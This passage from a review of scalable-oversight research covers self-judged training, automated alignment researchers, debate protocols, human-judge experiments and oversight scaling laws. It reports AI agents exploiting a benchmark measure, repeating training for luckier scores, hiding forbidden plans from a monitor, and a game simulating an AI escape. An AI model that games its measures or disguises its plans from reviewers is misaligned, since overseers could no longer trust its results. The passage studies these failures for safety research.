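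Other checks need no labels. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises while the model is still learning to follow the rubric, and levels off or falls when that learning stops. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the best true performance, so a developer could have used the peak to decide roughly when to stop training. However, this check can't reveal a flaw in the rubric.

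Developers can also give self-judgment a smaller role. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent's reward depends mostly on whether it completed the task, and its criticism of its own steps adds a small amount. GPT-5.5 checked the agent's verdicts and looked for signs of deception, and the researchers concluded that the self-criticism was reliable in practice. This reward design works where developers can check whether the task succeeded without relying on the model's own judgment.

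### When AI does the research and people choose the measure

If models can write the training data and grade the answers, people are left to write the specification, decide what to measure and inspect the results. Two studies from Anthropic show this division of labor when AI also does much of the alignment research.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for an AI beyond their judgment. The score is the share of the performance gap that training closes, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost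 of about $18,000.

The researchers could run this experiment only because they had the correct answers. Even so, the agents tried to exploit the measure. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. Another found a way to run the code it was supposed to assess and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. The agents' best method transferred well to new math problems and less well to code, and it did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

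The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers in every comparison, although the researchers could not revise theirs. About three quarters of the methods trained the model on text it had written, so this was largely self-alignment, although another AI designed the training.

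In their experiment most relevant to scalable oversight, they used one model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That is substantial alignment from little new text, but the score covers ten failures that researchers already knew how to look for.

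### Whether the remaining work grows

In the formula for required input, most of the remaining human work belongs to $R(c)$, which people have to repeat for each model. The main exception is the specification, which seems to be reusable, since Zhang and colleagues used a text written for Claude on a model from another company. The text still has to be written with care. Without the chapter on helpfulness, the model's score on harmless tasks dropped by about ten points, and with only the titles of the principles, its misbehavior fell less than with the full text. But there's no obvious reason a more capable model should need a longer text, and it may well need a shorter one if it understands the reasons better.

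Tests become outdated faster, because people have to find or build harder ones as models improve. Chen and colleagues rejected tests on which a model already did very well. They also read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a test. With roughly four to six tests for each of ten failures, that comes to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. This is several times the amount of human text used to build Dromedary, but a count of labels would not include it. People have to repeat this work for each generation of models, but the amount could stay about the same as long as they know which failures to test for.

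New kinds of failure are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no test because they were absent or too minor in weaker models, and an automated researcher can't reduce failures that nobody measures. Other failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each measurement requires a long run. Both problems would increase the work of choosing measures as models become more capable.

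Audits are the human work most likely to grow. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable agents to produce more complex work and have more ways to misbehave, so people would have more to look for and more trouble seeing it. They also warn against counting results that share an assumption as independent evidence. Ten studies suggesting that a model is safe provide little more assurance than one if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

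A version of this problem arose in the second Anthropic study. Its agents tried 1,601 methods, far too many for people to rerun, so an AI monitor read the records of their work and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. Claude confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most of them, the agent had trained the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

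Since the agents also ran on Opus 4.8, the reviewer may have missed whatever cheating that model tends to overlook. People could check by reading 100 random records that the monitor had passed. If they found no cheating, they could be fairly confident that at most about 3 percent of all the records it passed contained any, however many methods the agents had tried. But each record would take longer to read as the agents' work got longer and more complex, and finding no cheating is reassuring only if the readers would recognize it.

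## How many human judgments a debate between AIs needs

The self-alignment papers give a few cases from which readers must infer how the need for human input will grow. Research on debate between AIs has proved how the number of human judgments grows with the length of the work under review, but the proofs rest on assumptions about people and AIs that may not hold.

In a debate, one AI defends an answer and another tries to show that it is wrong. They narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it by ruling on one small point. In training, the winner earns the reward. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, both AIs should learn to argue honestly, even about answers the person could not judge as a whole.

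### One ruling for an argument of any length

A misplaced comma in a contract can cost a company millions, so every passage matters. But no developer can pay lawyers to read every contract a model drafts in training. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use this example in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* to introduce their main result, that under certain conditions a person has to check only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

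In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and a person checks only that step. If all of Alice's steps are right, she wins whichever one Bob names. If her conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob wins by naming it. The person therefore makes only one ruling, whether the argument has ten steps or ten million. The person can also question a copy of either debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for a lying debater to keep its story consistent.

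The method is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the work of the honest debater, who needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires. This holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

The debaters often have to predict what a person would say about a step, but only the final disputed step goes to a real person. After training, no one judges that step either, and the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The human work is therefore the number of training debates multiplied by the number of rulings in each. The theorem limits the rulings per debate, but not how many debates the AIs need before they argue well, or how often developers must repeat the training for new models. In the formula for required input, the theorem stops one part of $L(d,c)$ from growing and does not change $R(c)$.

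### When people disagree about a step

The simplest version assumes that a given question always gets the same answer, whoever judges it. Real judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyzed a judge who answers each question "yes" with some probability.

Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, which is a matter of judgment. Alice leaves one study out and predicts that three quarters of people would find it flawed. Bob disputes her prediction. The developer then asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

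Small errors can add up over a long argument, so the result depends on a number $K$, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the judgments. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most $\delta$ for every question, the probability of the conclusion must shift by less than $K\delta$. When the conclusion depends on a single judgment, $K$ is about 1. When 1,000 judgments must all come out "yes", lowering the probability of each from 100 to 99.99 percent lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 90 percent, so $K$ is close to 1,000.

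The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the argument except through $K$. In the published version it is

$$r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil$$

For $K = 1$ this comes to about 20 million judgments of one disputed step. At a minute each, they would take one person around 166 years of full-time work, and there aren't 20 million people qualified to assess a caffeine trial. The number is large because the raters' share has to match Alice's prediction to within a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins 60 percent of the time, so a developer would have to repeat the debate to be confident of the result.

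The researchers presumably chose these constants to make the proof simple, and a version they checked in Lean uses different ones. Measuring a share to within ten points takes only a few hundred raters. But the example shows that a "constant" number of judgments can still be very large, because "constant" means only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The number also grows with the square of $K$, so the method loses most of its benefit when a conclusion depends on every step. It saves human work on long arguments only if $K$ is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

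### Counting the bits a judge reads

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), gives a much smaller number for an idealized judge who never makes mistakes. It defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question's input or the debate, to be sure of the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does. The debate itself can be any length.

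Alice and Bob debate the result of a computation made up of simple logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, then Alice's output for the gate and its two inputs. If Alice wrote that 1 AND 1 is 0, the judge sees the mistake and rules for Bob.

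With $s$ gates, Bob needs $\log_2 s$ bits to name one, so the judge reads at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits in total. Each doubling of the computation adds a single bit.

| Gates in the computation | Bits that name the gate | Bits that check it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousand ($2^{10}$) | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| About a million ($2^{20}$) | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| About a trillion ($2^{40}$) | 40 | 3 | 43 |

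All of the growth is in the bits that name the gate. The part that requires any checking stays at three bits.

The same trick works on the judge's reasoning. If deciding the winner takes a long computation, Alice can write that out too, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for any problem efficient debates can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These problems include some that would take a computer astronomically long to solve, such as determining who can force a win in large versions of certain board games. Reading randomly chosen bits would barely help. Any judge must read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input.

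According to the paper's practical summary, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is roughly the minimum. If the number of gates in the judge's computation is the square of the input's length, the upper bound is 43 bits.

The number of bits a human judge reads is a poor measure of the judge's work, though. Anyone can check an AND gate in a second, but a careful reviewer might need a day to answer "Is this trial methodologically flawed?", even though that answer is also one bit. The reviewer has to read the trial, know the field and perhaps ask for the data. If harder tasks lead to harder disputes, judges can end up spending more hours on the same number of rulings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the number of judgments needed.

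### Whether a person can judge each step

The 2023 theorem covers only reasoning that a person could check in full, given enough time. Many cases of oversight fit this description, including the one Shlegeris considers typical, in which the AI's actions are understandable but too numerous to review. Debate would be very useful in such cases, but it would not help with a proof whose individual steps no mathematician can follow.

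Some work also fails in ways that no single step reveals. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that carries out a social science project. One unstated requirement is that it shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then build the analysis around the most surprising one. The AI could break this rule even if every calculation were correct. Bob can still object, but only if the dispute can cover what Alice left out, and the person would then have to judge the project's whole design. The alignment research that worries Bowkis and colleagues may often be like this.

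Even when every step is easy to read, the judge has to be right about the step that the debaters choose. If people judged 99.9 percent of a million steps correctly, they would still get 1,000 wrong, and a dishonest debater needs only one of those. Bob could attack a sound step that people tend to reject, or Alice could hide her error in a step that people tend to accept. A debate therefore depends on how accurate people are on the steps they judge worst, which an average over randomly chosen steps would overstate. Hiring more raters doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for judges who vary but not for judges who are consistently wrong about some questions, which they list as an open problem.

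### When the honest side can't find the flaw

Bob can win only if he can locate Alice's error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges, that tested whether debaters could find such errors. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to the problem.

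*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) repeats an example from Barnes about whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that it has no factors. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows she's wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But neither of them has a practical way to tell which range contains a factor. If Bob picks a range at random, he'll almost certainly pick one where her claim is true, and the judge will rule for her.

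In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test. In other cases he might know that a conclusion is wrong but have no such shortcut. The debate would still need only one human ruling, but the wrong side would win even though that ruling was correct.

Both theorems rely on assumptions that rule out this problem. The 2026 paper assumes the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the flaw. The 2023 paper assumes both debaters follow an agreed procedure that is short enough for the honest one to carry out, so Bob can redo the work and see where Alice departed from the procedure. Neither assumption fits an AI that reaches a conclusion by its own method and then produces a long justification for it.

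The 2025 paper, by the same three researchers as the 2023 one, partly solves this problem. Bob now estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of having to name the false one, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If she can't tell which claim is false either, she can't take advantage of his uncertainty. But her argument has to be stable, which means that small errors in his estimates must not change the conclusion. The argument about the 1,000 ranges isn't stable, because a single false claim is enough to defeat it.

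This guarantee has two weaknesses, according to Li and colleagues. It holds on average, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small share of questions. Bob also has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, but the reply depends on the strategy, so he may have to work out how Alice is cheating. The protocol they published in October 2026 removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems by making honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

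The new rules penalize fragile arguments. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching an error, and checking 16 gives him a 99 percent chance. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses.

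The work needed rises quickly when the claims about papers themselves need arguments. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level, his chance of reaching an error five levels down is about one in 1,000, and at ten levels it is about one in a million. Checking everything would still take far more work, about 9.5 billion items for five levels if each claim branches into 99 at every level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better than theirs unless it assumes something about how human judgments are structured. They present this work as falling on the debaters. Most of the search can presumably use the debaters' predictions of what people would say, so it needn't take a million human rulings, but those predictions have to be accurate.

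It seems reasonable to distrust an argument that depends on every one of 50 uncertain judgments. Unfortunately, many safety claims depend on every judgment in this way. "None of these 10,000 changes to the program contains a backdoor" is false if even one change contains a backdoor. If Alice claimed only that most of the changes have no backdoor, the developer wouldn't get the assurance they wanted. For claims like this, the developer again has to rely on Bob's ability to find the flaw.

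### What happened when people were the judges

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge an AI's answers when they get simple kinds of help. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75 percent of the time. The participants knew it was usually but not always correct.

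In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a chat with GPT-3.5. Half first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which is roughly a debate with one round and no replies. Accuracy rose from slightly better than chance to 71 percent, but people would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments did help when the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

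The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then spending about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73 percent and the group without it scored 74 percent. Ten other people who did the research without an AI answer scored 73 percent, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

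The freelancers spent around 1,700 hours in total on research but were no more accurate than if they had simply trusted the AI. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports what one already believes. The study's second wave offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this didn't prevent the bias.

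Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and an unreliable assistant did better together than either did alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. That works as long as people can answer questions that the AI can't, which will be true less often as models improve.

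These studies don't refute the theorems, because the participants judged whole answers rather than one small disputed step, and they didn't see a full debate with rebuttals. Earlier experiments found that debate beats a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time, but that is a weak standard, since the model in these studies is much more reliable. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method beat showing human judges a leading model's own answer. One remedy is to hide from the judges which side the AI favors, though they may be able to guess.

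### Experts who can only rule answers out

When nobody can say which answer is right, specialists may still be able to rule some out. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient might be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) works out how many such judgments a developer would need to measure an AI's accuracy.

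Each question has $K$ possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. (This $K$ has nothing to do with the earlier one.) The developer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that field. Suppose the specialists have ruled out one option for each of many questions, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option on a share $q$ of them. Its accuracy is then estimated by

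$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options and $q = 0.9$, the estimate is 70 percent. An AI that guessed at random would avoid the ruled-out option three times in four, so $q$ would be 0.75 and the formula would correctly give 25 percent.

A "not this one" carries less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. For an estimate of the same precision, the number is

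$$n_{\text{ruled out}} = \left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n_{\text{correct}}$$

where $A$ is the AI's true accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 80 percent, this means 3.5 times as many labels. The 1,800 checks that would measure an error rate of around 5 percent become about 5,600. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent, roughly the situation in one of the paper's tests on Japanese financial reports, the factor is 71.

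For a fixed number of options, the factor falls as the AI becomes more accurate. With four options, it falls from 5 at 50 percent accuracy to 3 at 100 percent. This is one of the few cases where a formula shows that a more capable AI requires fewer labels. But the method measures average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and can't show whether any particular answer is right. It also assumes that the correct answer is on the list and that the specialists never rule it out. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from answer keys instead of using real specialists, so the experiments confirm the statistics but provide no evidence about people.

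### Judges weaker than the debaters

None of the theorems describes how the judge's accuracy changes as the debaters become more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates this with AI models in every role. A weaker "Guard" tries to oversee a stronger opponent in four games. In Debate, the Guard judges which side is right. In Mafia, villagers look for a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for malicious code hidden in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

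The measure of general capability is Elo, a rating system from chess. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A lead of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time. At that gap, the estimated chances of successful oversight are:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds (%) |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 |
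| Mafia | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 |
| Wargames | 9.4 |

Against still stronger systems the chances are lower.

Debate's success rate of 51.7 percent is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. The rate is much higher than in the other three games, but random players would almost never win those.

These figures are projections, not observed win rates. The researchers fitted curves to games between models, then calculated the best result from a chain of overseers in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The chain works only if every link does, so if each of four links worked 90 percent of the time, the chain would work only 66 percent of the time. The models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 points, so a gap of 400 is larger than any the researchers could test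 directly.

The game results were more encouraging for debate than the projection. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that continued, developers could improve oversight by improving the judge. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so a more capable judge may simply have known more of the answers. That advantage would disappear on questions beyond the judge's knowledge.

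Whichever explanation is right, developers don't seem to rely on these methods yet. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

The number of human judgments per question is separate from the reliability of the verdict. A coin toss needs no human judgment and would do almost as well as the projected judge in Debate. The freelancers did a great deal of work without improving on the AI's own answers. The theorems show that reliable verdicts could need very few judgments if the honest side can find the flaw and people can recognize it. To learn whether both conditions hold across a gap in capability, researchers would have to keep the number of rulings fixed, make the questions harder and the debaters stronger, and record how often the right side wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a related experiment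 among their open problems, which would test whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.
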